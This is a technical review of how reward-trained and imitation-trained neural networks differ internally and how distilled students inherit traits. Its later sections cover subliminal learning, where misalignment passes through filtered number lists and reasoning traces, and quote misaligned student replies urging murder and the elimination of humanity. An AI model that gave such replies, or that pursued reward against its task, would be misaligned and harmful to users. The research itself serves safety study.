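Which weights training changed may also indicate a model's ancestry. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. For any two runs, they divided the number of weights that both had changed by the number that at least one had changed. In one block of the network, this ratio was 0.55–0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37–0.47 expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO and a reward-based method changed many of the same weights when they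 started from the same checkpoint. Of the weights that DPO changed, the other method also changed 59.1%, compared with 23.0% expected by chance. Neither comparison included ordinary imitation training from the same starting model, so the shared pattern could come from that model rather than from reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's models show that a model's ancestry does not reveal its training signal. Qwen2.5-32B-Zero learned from reward and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from examples, but a lineage test would identify them as siblings because both started from Qwen2.5-32B. The test would find no relation between the distilled student and DeepSeek-R1, although the student learned its reasoning from an earlier checkpoint in R1's development.

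A classifier trained on public models could score well just by recognising the model family if most of its reward-trained examples descend from Qwen and most of its supervised ones from Llama. Using pairs with shared starting weights removes this shortcut within each pair. To check that the classifier hasn't memorised individual families, an experimenter can test it on pairs from a starting checkpoint absent from its training data.

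## What differs inside networks trained by reward and by imitation

Weights are hard to interpret because very different sets of weights can compute the same outputs. Researchers have therefore also examined *activations*, the numbers a network's units produce as it processes an input, and measured how learning about one input changes the network's response to others. The cleanest comparison would use matched pairs, but the best-known teacher-student experiments aimed instead to produce students that cope with new situations better than their teachers do.

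### Students that generalise better than their teachers

In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) trained randomly initialized student networks to copy deep Q-networks that had learned Atari games. Some students copied the Q-values of all actions, and others copied the chosen action. The researchers then added random noise to the game screens, or blended two screens into one, and checked whether each network still chose the same action. Both kinds of student did so more often than their teachers. The students that copied actions were the most robust, and they matched or nearly matched the teacher's score in three of the four games.

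The same paper reports results on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels. The teachers learned from 10 levels per game with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that usually trains a *critic*, which predicts future reward, alongside the policy. The students copied the teachers' action probabilities on the teachers' rollouts. On new levels, the students scored significantly higher than their teachers in five games, so these pairs match at best on the levels they trained on.

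In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) used a method called Iterated Relearning, which periodically replaces the agent with a freshly initialised student that has learned to copy it, and then continues reinforcement learning with the student. This improved PPO's scores on new ProcGen levels. On one game, Climber, scores rose on new levels but not on the training levels, which suggests that the agent had learned something more general. The students also learned from the reward while copying, so they weren't pure imitators, and they did worse without the reward term in the loss.

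### Moving targets as a cause

Igl and colleagues attribute the teachers' weaker generalisation to training data that keeps changing. Early in training, an agent in a maze mostly sees the area around the entrance, and it reaches the junctions near the exit only once its policy improves. The network therefore first learns from a narrow, unrepresentative set of situations, and what it learns then may persist.

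They tested this idea without reinforcement learning on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. They trained image classifiers for 2,500 passes through the data and altered the data for the first 1,000. Some networks began with a small share of the images, some with wrong labels that the researchers gradually corrected, and some with partly random labels that changed after every pass. The last 1,500 passes used the full, correct data. Accuracy on the training images recovered almost completely, but accuracy on new images stayed well below that of a network trained on the full, correct data throughout.

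Igl and colleagues then trained fresh students on the answers that these damaged networks gave for the training images. The students never received the true labels, yet they did as well on new images as a network trained normally. Neither the teachers nor the students were trained by reward, so reward can't explain why the students generalised better. A diagnostic that treated poor generalisation as a sign of reward would have wrongly identified these teachers as reward-trained.

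The researchers' explanation is that a network tends to reuse features it has already learned. It replaces an early feature that is useless for the final task, but keeps and builds on one that is fairly useful, even if not ideal. To test this, they trained networks on altered data, then on correct data, and measured how useful the early features were for the final task. Early features that supported only about 30% accuracy did little lasting harm, while those that supported about 60% led to a marked drop in final accuracy.

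Lyle and colleagues point to another kind of moving target. A Q-network learns from the immediate reward plus its own prediction of the reward that will follow from the next situation, rather than from the total reward observed by the end of the episode. This is known as *bootstrapping*. The target keeps changing because the network's prediction changes during training.

Suppose the policy is fixed and the predictions are stored in a table. The error in the table is a sum of patterns, and under bootstrapping each pattern $i$ shrinks at its own rate:

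$$\text{error}_i(t)=e^{-(1-\gamma\lambda_i)\,t}\;\text{error}_i(0).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount applied to future reward, and $\lambda_i$ describes how smoothly the error pattern varies from one situation to the next. $\lambda_i$ is 1 for an error that is the same everywhere and −1 for an error that changes sign at every step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the alternating error has fallen to 14% of its original size by $t=1$, while the uniform error is still at 99%. If the agent instead learned from the total reward that followed each situation, both errors would shrink at the same rate.

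A network that learns by bootstrapping trains early on targets that vary sharply between similar situations, and learns the broad pattern only later. Lyle and colleagues argue that this pushes it towards treating every situation separately, like a lookup table. A student that copies the finished network gets the broad pattern from the start.

They measure this tendency with the *update rank*. Take $n$ situations $x_1,\dots,x_n$, make one training step on situation $x_i$ alone, and record how much the prediction changes for every situation $x_j$:

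$$A_{ij}=V_{\theta_i}(x_j)-V_{\theta}(x_j).$$

$V_\theta$ is the network's prediction before the step and $V_{\theta_i}$ its prediction afterwards. The researchers repeat this for every $x_i$, each time from the same original weights, and compute the rank of the resulting matrix. With three situations, the two extremes might look like this:

$$A_{\text{lookup}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0&0\\0&0.1&0\\0&0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_{\text{shared}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

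The lookup table's matrix has rank 3, because learning about one situation doesn't change the predictions for the others. The other matrix has rank 1, because every update changes all predictions equally. For real networks, Lyle and colleagues ignore negligible components when they count the rank.

In Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank of Q-networks rose above that of an untrained network, while networks trained without any reward kept a low rank. The ProcGen results count against using update rank to diagnose reward training. One agent there had separate policy and critic networks. Early in training, its critic had a markedly higher rank than the policy networks, although all of them belonged to reward-trained agents. Later the policy networks sometimes overtook it, so the rank of a finished network is hard to interpret even when the task is known. The bootstrapping explanation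 also doesn't apply to language models trained with GRPO, which has no critic.

### What later work adds

Weltevrede and colleagues consider the bootstrapping account only an indirect explanation of why students generalise well. They prove a bound on how far a policy that averages the outputs of a group of students can fall short of the best policy in new situations. The bound requires a teacher that is optimal in the training situations but assumes nothing about how the teacher learned. It gets tighter as the training situations become more varied. It also gets tighter as the number of students $N$ grows, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$.

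The results from their simulated robot arm were consistent with the bound. With training data from four shoulder positions, averaging the outputs of ten students raised the score in new positions from 0.78 to 0.86, and averaging a hundred raised it to 0.98. In a version of the task where the arm's starting pose also varied, recording the teacher from extra random poses raised a single student's score in new situations from 0.39 to 0.49. The training signal was the same in all these comparisons, so how well a student generalises is weak evidence about the signal that trained it.

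Copying can also help when the teacher's training data never changed. Igl and colleagues cite earlier work in which students classified new images more accurately than supervised teachers with the same architecture. An experimenter who finds a student more robust than its reward-trained teacher therefore needs a control. The simplest is to train another fresh network to copy the student. If the second copy improves on the first by about as much as the first improved on the teacher, the gain comes from copying into a fresh network and is unrelated to reward. Comparing the update ranks of all three networks would also show whether the lookup-table tendency disappears without reward.

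### Networks trained on the same task without distillation

Three papers compare networks trained by reward with networks trained by imitation. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues, 2025) compares small recurrent networks. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compare language models. All three report clear internal differences, but none of the comparisons uses a matched pair, in which one network is trained to copy the other.

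| Study | Where the supervised targets came from | How similar the behaviour was | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kononov and colleagues | The rules of the task | Training stopped at 95% accuracy for both | PPO also trained a critic |
| Shi and colleagues | Correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B | Not matched: 68.4% and 77.0% on MATH-500, 19.6% and 50.5% on CommonsenseQA | Supervised learning rate 50 times higher |
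| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | Completions for a set of science questions | Compared within broad bands of accuracy | Reward-trained model had supervised training first |

The percentages for Shi and colleagues are for the supervised and reward-trained versions of Qwen3-4B-Base.

Kononov and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 250 units on a decision task. On each trial, a network received two noisy signals and a cue indicating which one mattered. It had to wait through a delay and then report whether that signal was positive or negative. One group learned with PPO, and the other learned from targets that specified "keep waiting" at every step except the last, when the target was the right answer.

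The researchers left the signals on for much longer than usual to see where the trained networks' activity settled. In supervised networks it almost always settled at a fixed point, a pattern that no longer changes. In reward-trained networks it often went into a lasting oscillation, particularly when the signals were weak and the right answer was hard to determine. The groups of units for positive and negative signals were also about equal in size in reward-trained networks, but usually unequal in supervised ones.

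Kononov and colleagues conclude that the learning algorithm is a main factor in how a network solves a task. The evidence is good for the networks they trained, but they note that they studied only one type of task, one reward-based training method and one supervised method. When they drew the starting weights from a wider range, oscillations became much more common in the reward-trained networks but hardly changed in the supervised ones. A diagnostic based on oscillations would therefore also depend on the starting weights.

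Networks that are equally accurate on ordinary trials may also behave differently when the signals stay on for longer, which is when the oscillations appeared. For a proper test, an experimenter could train new networks, from the same starting weights, to copy the PPO networks' action probabilities. If the copies also oscillated, the oscillation would be a property of the policy, regardless of the training signal. If they settled at fixed points while behaving the same way, the reward or the source of the rollouts would be a better explanation.

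**Features in language models.** Shi and colleagues used a *crosscoder*, a network that describes the activations of several models with one shared list of features. For each feature, the crosscoder learns how much the feature contributes to each model's activations. In a comparison of a base model with a trained version of it, the score

$$\text{NRN}=\frac{\lVert w_{\text{trained}}\rVert_1}{\lVert w_{\text{base}}\rVert_1+\lVert w_{\text{trained}}\rVert_1}$$

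is 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and 1 for a feature found only in the trained model. Here $w$ is the feature's contribution to a model, so contributions of size 1 in the base model and 3 in the trained model give a score of 0.75.

Most features scored about 0.5 after either kind of training, but supervised training produced many features that scored above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced very few. Features also appeared in a different order. The 50 features most specific to the supervised model stayed largely the same from early in training, while those most specific to the reward-trained model kept changing until near the end.

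Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method, since both models learned from the same mathematics problems. But the solutions they learned from differed, because the supervised model learned to write like Qwen3-32B and the reward-trained model learned from its own attempts. The supervised model also had a much higher learning rate, which can by itself change many more weights and cause more forgetting. Either difference could produce new features even if the training signal had no effect. Training a student on the reward-trained model's own solutions, at the same learning rate, would remove both differences.

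The paper also credits the reward-trained models' success on other subjects to a small set of features, 50 in one model and 16 in another. The test used only questions that the base model got wrong and the reward-trained model got right. Switching the features off made the reward-trained Qwen3-4B model fail 14–46% of these questions, depending on the benchmark. Strengthening them in its base model let it answer 21–38% of the questions correctly.

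These figures are less impressive than they sound. The reward-trained model started at 100% on these questions and the base model at 0%, so any disturbance could only lower the first score and raise the second. Random guessing would score 25% on a benchmark with four options per question. Some gains were well above that, such as 55.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, but others were below it. Disturbing an equal number of randomly chosen features would be a better baseline.

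**Attention heads.** Rojas Nunez and colleagues studied attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between positions in the text. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and searched each version for a *circuit*, a set of heads that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on the task. The untrained model's circuit had 297 heads, or 51.6% of the total, which implies 576 heads in all. Circuits this large would overlap a good deal by chance. The last column below gives the overlap expected if each trained model's circuit were a random selection of heads.

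| Model | Heads in its circuit | Share of the original circuit's heads kept | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | About 265 | 52% | 46% |
| Reward-trained | About 296 | 68% | 51% |

The reward-trained model's circuit is clearly closer to the original, while the supervised model's is only slightly closer than a random set of heads would be. The overlap between two searches of the same unchanged model would be a useful baseline. If those searches shared only 70% of their heads, the reward-trained model would have kept nearly everything the method can detect.

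The result is also harder to interpret because the training order is unclear. The paper describes the reward-trained model as a continuation of the supervised one, which would mean it learned from both signals. In that case, reinforcement learning may have restored heads that supervised training had displaced, rather than preserved them. Yet the paper's training curves show both models starting with the complete original circuit, as if training for each had started from the original model. The reward-trained model kept more of its older skills than the supervised one, even though its outputs had a higher KL divergence from the original model's. That fits poorly with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that distance predicts forgetting, but the result comes from one model and one task.

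### Do value neurons reveal reward training?

A more direct approach is to look inside the network for predictions of future reward. Many reinforcement learning methods train a network to make such predictions, so finding them might suggest that the network learned from reward. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report that language models contain these predictions and that they can be read from a small share of the model's neurons. A neuron here is one coordinate of the *hidden state*, the list of numbers that a layer passes on to the next.

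Xu and colleagues trained a small network, called a *probe*, to predict from one layer's hidden state whether the model would answer correctly. They then removed from its input the neurons it relied on least. The probe predicted about as well with less than 1% of the neurons as with all of them, and they call the remaining ones *value neurons*. They found *dopamine neurons* in a similar way, with a probe for sudden changes in the chance of success. One such neuron peaked when the model found a key step in a solution and dipped when it made a mistake. The name comes from the brain's dopamine neurons, whose activity reflects the difference between expected and received reward.

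The predictions are informative but far from exact. Before the model began its answer, the value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. AUC is the probability that a question the model will get right receives a higher score than one it will get wrong, so 0.5 is chance. Predicting from question length alone gave 0.62. At the end of the answer, the value neurons' AUC was mostly above 0.8.

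Xu and colleagues tested whether the model uses these neurons by setting the top 1% in a single layer to zero. The model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and its accuracy on MATH-500 was 75.2%.

| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Neurons chosen by Wanda removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
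| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Removing neurons important to a probe for the next token had almost no effect. Removing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 points, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other.

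The model clearly needs these neurons for reasoning, but not necessarily because they predict reward. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and name two possible problems. Probes trained on different rollouts might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations. Several extra controls for important or unusually active parts of the network caused much smaller drops, which makes the second problem less likely without ruling it out. Answer length may also matter, because a small disturbance at each of the many steps in a mathematical solution could ruin it, whereas a factual answer is short.

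Which models have value neurons matters more for a diagnostic. Xu and colleagues found them in Qwen, Llama and Phi models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks that included coding and following instructions. They also compared the value neurons of the original Qwen2.5-7B, before reinforcement learning, with those of two models that different research groups had trained from it by reward. The table gives the overlap among the top 1% of neurons, calculated as the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

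| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Original model and first reward-trained model | 0.283 |
| Original model and second reward-trained model | 0.290 |
| The two reward-trained models | 0.236 |
| Expected by chance | 0.005 |

The original model already had value neurons, many of them in the same places as in the reward-trained models. It resembled each of those models at least as closely as they resembled each other. The presence of value neurons therefore does not show that a model went through reinforcement learning.

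A model that learns to continue human text can do so better if it recognises when an argument is going wrong, since people who notice an error tend to go back and correct it. A student that starts from the same checkpoint as its teacher would have value neurons before either received further training. Reward may make the predictions of success from these neurons more accurate. A matched pair could show whether it does, if an experimenter trained separate probes on teacher and student and compared how well each probe predicts its own model's success.

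### The reward that a policy implies

Even without looking inside a model, it is sometimes possible to work out what reward its behaviour is best suited to. Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the form that Hou and colleagues give, the trainer looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises, for each prompt $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

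Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, take the starting model's probabilities, multiply each by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale them so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

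Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Substituting this expression for $r$ turns the trainer's objective into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

The equation for $r$ also works in reverse. Someone who has the probabilities before and after training, and knows $\beta$, can calculate the reward up to the term $\beta\log Z(x)$. That term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when comparing two of them. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and a prompt has three possible answers:

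| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.110 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.069 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.069 |

B and C must have had equal rewards, and the reward for A must have been about 0.18 higher. The rewards for A, B and C could have been 0.18, 0 and 0, or 1.18, 1 and 1, because both sets lead to the same policy.

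The calculation uses only output probabilities, so we cannot tell from it whether a model was trained by reward or by imitation. If a student learned by imitation to give the three answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, it would have the same *implicit reward* as its teacher, relative to the same starting model, even though it never received a reward.

If the student is only an approximate copy, the implied rewards depend on which answers' probabilities it gets wrong. If it gives A 0.58 and B 0.27, the implied reward difference is 0.17, which is still close. Errors on rare answers can have a larger effect. If the teacher gives an answer a probability of 0.001 and the student gives it 0.00001, their implicit rewards for it differ by 0.46, more than twice the gap between A and B, but the answer adds only about 0.005 to the forward KL. A pair can therefore pass a check on average KL and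 still imply quite different rewards for unusual answers.

Every policy has an implicit reward if it and the starting model both give every answer a nonzero probability, even a policy trained on human demonstrations or random text. The formula recovers the reward used in training only if there was one, the trainer used this penalty, and training reached the best possible policy. Many trainers leave out the penalty, as did those in both language-model comparisons above, and then $\beta$ has no true value.

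Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the implicit reward can be a poor guide. They had models write solutions one paragraph at a time and compared ways of choosing among four candidates for each paragraph. Choosing by the implicit reward, the log-ratio between the reward-trained and base models, gave an average accuracy of 63.5% on MATH-500, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 72.3% for choosing with the dopamine neurons. On GSM8K, with one model, the log-ratio beat random choice, 92.8% to 90.7%.

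A model can also have an implicit reward without having reward as a goal. A written list of the probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 has the same implicit reward as the model in the example, but a list has no goals. Similarly, a model can predict success without having success as a goal. Xu and colleagues suggest that value neurons might help researchers study models that seek reward, but they describe the connection as a hypothesis that needs testing.

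A test for such a goal would have to separate the reward from the behaviour that usually earns it. For example, a prompt could state that the grader now gives points for wrong answers. A language model that aims at reward would then have a reason to answer wrongly, while one that had only acquired the habit of solving problems would not, even though the two could have identical implicit rewards on ordinary prompts. A student that matched a reward-seeking teacher on these unusual prompts as well would also answer wrongly, having learned to do so without ever receiving a reward.

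## How traits pass to a student through unrelated data

A student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that contains no detectable sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a language model that favoured owls write lists of numbers, then trained a second model on the lists. The second model became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The researchers call this hidden trait transmission "subliminal learning". They released a preprint in July 2025, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026.

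This is why the student in a matched pair with shared starting weights may still pick up the teacher's visible habits after those habits are filtered out of the data.

### The procedure

All of the language-model experiments follow the same steps:

1. Choose a *reference model*, from which both teacher and student will start.
2. Give one copy a trait, either by fine-tuning it or through a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). This copy is the teacher.
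3. Have the teacher produce outputs in a narrow, unrelated domain, such as lists of numbers.
4. Discard outputs that break the required format or refer to the trait.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the reference model on the remaining outputs. This copy is the student.
6. Remove any system prompt and ask the student questions that would reveal the trait.

In the main experiment, the reference model was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The researchers told the teacher in its system prompt that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They then gave it the start of a number sequence, which it continued with an answer such as "285, 574, 384". They sampled 30,000 answers from each teacher. The format filter removed 23% to 38% of them, and the researchers drew 10,000 from the rest so that every student trained on the same amount of data.

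The student then named its teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The control student, trained on number lists that the reference model wrote without a system prompt, did so 12% of the time. The control is needed because fine-tuning a model on thousands of number lists could change its answers about animals whatever the lists contained. Comparing the owl student only with the untrained reference model would not rule that out.

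The rates depend on how the evaluator asks. With another reference model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Cloud and colleagues had more success when they put a few numbers before the question about animals, which made it look more like the training data. The rates also count how often a word comes up, and a student might mention owls more often without preferring them. Also asking for the student's least favourite animal would help to distinguish a preference from more frequent mentions.

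A system prompt is a convenient way to create a teacher, but it leaves the weights unchanged. Cloud and colleagues therefore repeated the animal experiment with teachers fine-tuned to have the preference, and the trait again passed to the students. These teachers are closer to a reward-trained model, whose habits are also in its weights.

### Code, reasoning and harmful answers

Traits also passed to students when the teachers wrote code instead of numbers. Code is harder to filter, since a variable name or comment can refer to the trait, but it is closer to what developers use to train models.

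The researchers then replaced the harmless preferences with *misalignment*, here a tendency to give harmful answers that the developers didn't intend. One teacher had learned to write code with security flaws, which can also make a model give harmful answers on other subjects. It produced number lists, and the researchers removed numbers with negative associations, including 666 and 911, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Students trained on the remaining lists were still more likely to give harmful answers. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, a student gave the reply that Live Science used as a title, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a student proposed eliminating humanity.

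In another experiment, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues kept only the solutions that reached the correct answer and whose reasoning showed no misalignment, but the student trained on them still became misaligned. Students trained on aligned teachers' reasoning did not become misaligned, a result Brodsky also reports in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*. Training on mathematical reasoning alone therefore did not cause the misalignment.

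This experiment is the closest of them all to how people build reasoning students. DeepSeek, for example, also kept only correct solutions when it prepared the data for R1's students. The result shows that training examples with correct answers and unobjectionable reasoning can still pass on the teacher's traits, at least when teacher and student come from the same base model.

Cloud and colleagues failed to transmit some traits, such as wealth-seeking behaviour. They also saw side effects, such as a student of an owl-loving teacher becoming fonder of other birds. A related trait can even strengthen more than the intended one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that preferred emerald raised the student's log-probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". An evaluator who tests only for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss part of what the student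 acquired.

It is unclear how detailed a transmitted trait can be. Favourite animals and trees are simple traits, as Cloud and colleagues acknowledge, and the reference model already has a concept of an owl. Raising the probability of a familiar answer seems much easier than teaching a new fact, such as a long password. Later results are mixed. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports transmission on seven new tasks, but in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), prompted teachers produced a meaningful effect in only one of four models.

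### Looking for a clue in the data

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American she suspected that the filters had missed references to the teachers' traits. Cloud and colleagues read many examples and found no such references. They also used language models to classify the data by trait, but this didn't work reliably. According to Cloud, even the model that generated the numbers could not classify them by trait better than chance.

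They also tried *in-context learning*, in which a model is given examples in its prompt and its weights don't change. If the number lists contained a readable hint about owls, a model with many of them in its prompt might show the preference or identify it. The model did neither reliably, although training on the same kind of data did pass on the preference.

A small calculation shows how a dataset can carry a signal that no single example reveals. Suppose the next number in a list can be any of 1,000 values, all equally likely. The owl prompt makes half of them 10% more likely and the other half 10% less likely, and which half depends on the numbers before. The KL divergence per number is

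$$\tfrac12(1.1\ln1.1)+\tfrac12(0.9\ln0.9)\approx0.005,$$

or 0.05 for a list of ten numbers. By the inequality used earlier for rollouts, even a test that knows both models' exact probabilities can identify the source of a single list at most 58% of the time. Over 10,000 lists the divergence adds up to about 500, and the same test would almost never be wrong about the dataset as a whole. A human reader, or a model that was only shown the lists, doesn't know which numbers to count.

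In this example, each number could still be equally common overall, because only the order carries the signal. That would fit what Cloud and colleagues also found, that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect, a result cited in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026). The real probabilities are certainly less tidy than the ones in this example.

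The best evidence against an overlooked reference to the trait in the data comes from students with a different base model. If the number lists contained a reference to owls that any reader could understand, they should affect those students too. But lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed the preferences of a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. Qwen2.5 can also show the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct among the models in which Cloud and colleagues found it when teacher and student matched.

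Qwen2.5 splits numbers into tokens differently from OpenAI's models, which might have destroyed the signal. However, transmission also failed between GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which all use the same tokenizer. Among the pairs of different models, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other. Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. If so, transmission depends on shared starting weights, and a common developer or tokenizer isn't enough.

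### The theorem for shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why starting weights might matter. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes one small step of gradient descent to imitate the teacher's outputs, its step cannot point away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs.

The proof is short when the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $d_T$ the teacher's step, so that the teacher's new weights are $\theta_0+d_T$. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the network's outputs for input $x$. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the table of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on each output, measured at $\theta_0$. If $d_T$ is small, the teacher's outputs change by approximately $J(x)\,d_T$:

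$$f(x;\theta_0+d_T)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+J(x)\,d_T.$$

The student's loss, averaged over whatever inputs the trainer chose, is

$$L_S(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta_0+d_T)\rVert^2\big].$$

At the start, the student's outputs differ from the teacher's by $-J(x)\,d_T$, so the gradient of this loss is $-\mathbb{E}_x[J(x)^\top J(x)]\,d_T$. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the student in the opposite direction:

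$$d_S=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]\,d_T.$$

Now take the inner product of the two steps, which is positive if they point less than 90° apart and negative if they point more than 90° apart:

$$d_T^\top d_S=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[d_T^\top J(x)^\top J(x)\,d_T\big]=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert J(x)\,d_T\rVert^2\big]\ \ge\ 0.$$

The right-hand side is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's step leaves its outputs unchanged, to this order of approximation, on essentially all the inputs the student trains on. The argument holds even if those inputs are unrelated to what the teacher learned.

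The result also limits what happens to the teacher's own objective. Suppose the teacher's step was gradient descent on a loss $L_T$ with learning rate $\eta_T$, so that $d_T=-\eta_T\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$. The student's step then changes that loss by approximately

$$\nabla L_T(\theta_0)^\top d_S=-\frac{1}{\eta_T}\,d_T^\top d_S\ \le\ 0.$$

If the teacher took its one training step on the sentence "My favourite animal is the owl", a student trained to imitate the teacher on number lists should therefore assign that sentence at least as high a probability as it did before the imitation training.

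Language models usually learn probabilities, for which squared error is the wrong loss, but the argument changes very little. If the student minimises the forward KL divergence, the middle of the formula gains a matrix $H(x)$:

$$d_S=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top H(x)\,J(x)\big]\,d_T.$$

For any list of numbers $v$, one per token, $v^\top H(x)\,v$ is the variance of $v$ under the starting model's token probabilities. Variance can't be negative, so the inner product can't be either. A student trained on sampled tokens follows this direction only on average, because each token is a random draw.

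Filtering is a bigger departure from the theorem. Training on filtered outputs moves the student towards the kind of output that passes the filter, even if the teacher is identical to the reference model. In the number experiment, students learned both to imitate their teachers and to follow the format. The control student's data went through the same filter, so comparing a student with the control removes most of that effect.

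### An example with two weights

Consider a network with two weights and one training input, with $J=(1,\,2)$. The output rises by 1 per unit of the first weight and by 2 per unit of the second. Let the teacher's step be $d_T=(0.10,\,-0.02)$. Its output changes by

$$J\,d_T=1\times0.10+2\times(-0.02)=0.06.$$

The student wants to raise its output by 0.06 too, and gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the output. With a learning rate of 0.2,

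$$d_S=0.2\times0.06\times(1,\,2)=(0.012,\,0.024).$$

The inner product is $0.10\times0.012+(-0.02)\times0.024=0.00072$, which is positive, as the theorem requires. The angle between the two steps is about 75°, so the student has moved only slightly towards the teacher. Its second weight has moved away from the teacher's, increasing while the teacher's decreased.

Suppose the network also has a hidden trait, whose strength is the first weight minus the second. The trainer never shows this quantity to the student.

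| | First weight | Second weight | Trained output | Hidden trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the teacher | +0.10 | −0.02 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| Change in the student | +0.012 | +0.024 | +0.06 | −0.012 |

The student now matches the teacher exactly on the training input, but its trait has moved the wrong way. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the loss that produced the teacher's step. That step can also give the teacher other traits that point in a somewhat different direction.

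More varied data would help the student recover the teacher's weights. Suppose the trainer adds a second input with $J=(1,\,0)$, on which the teacher's output rises by 0.10. Only the teacher's own weight change fits both outputs, so a student trained until it matches both would acquire the hidden trait in full. Large language models have billions of weights, and a narrow dataset probably leaves many directions of weight change undetermined.

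The example also shows what goes wrong without shared starting weights. A student could give the same initial output as the teacher but have different weights, so that its Jacobian is $(-1,\,2)$. To raise its output by 0.06, it takes the step $(-0.012,\,0.024)$, whose inner product with the teacher's step is −0.00168. This student copies the output just as well, but its weights move away from the teacher's.

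### What the theorem means for reward-trained teachers

The proof treats the teacher's step as a small change in the weights, whatever produced it, so it covers a small step of reinforcement learning as well as one of supervised training. If the teacher followed the exact gradient of its expected reward, then a student that imitates it on unrelated inputs takes a step that doesn't lower the student's own expected reward, to the same order of approximation. The student doesn't need access to the reward or the task.

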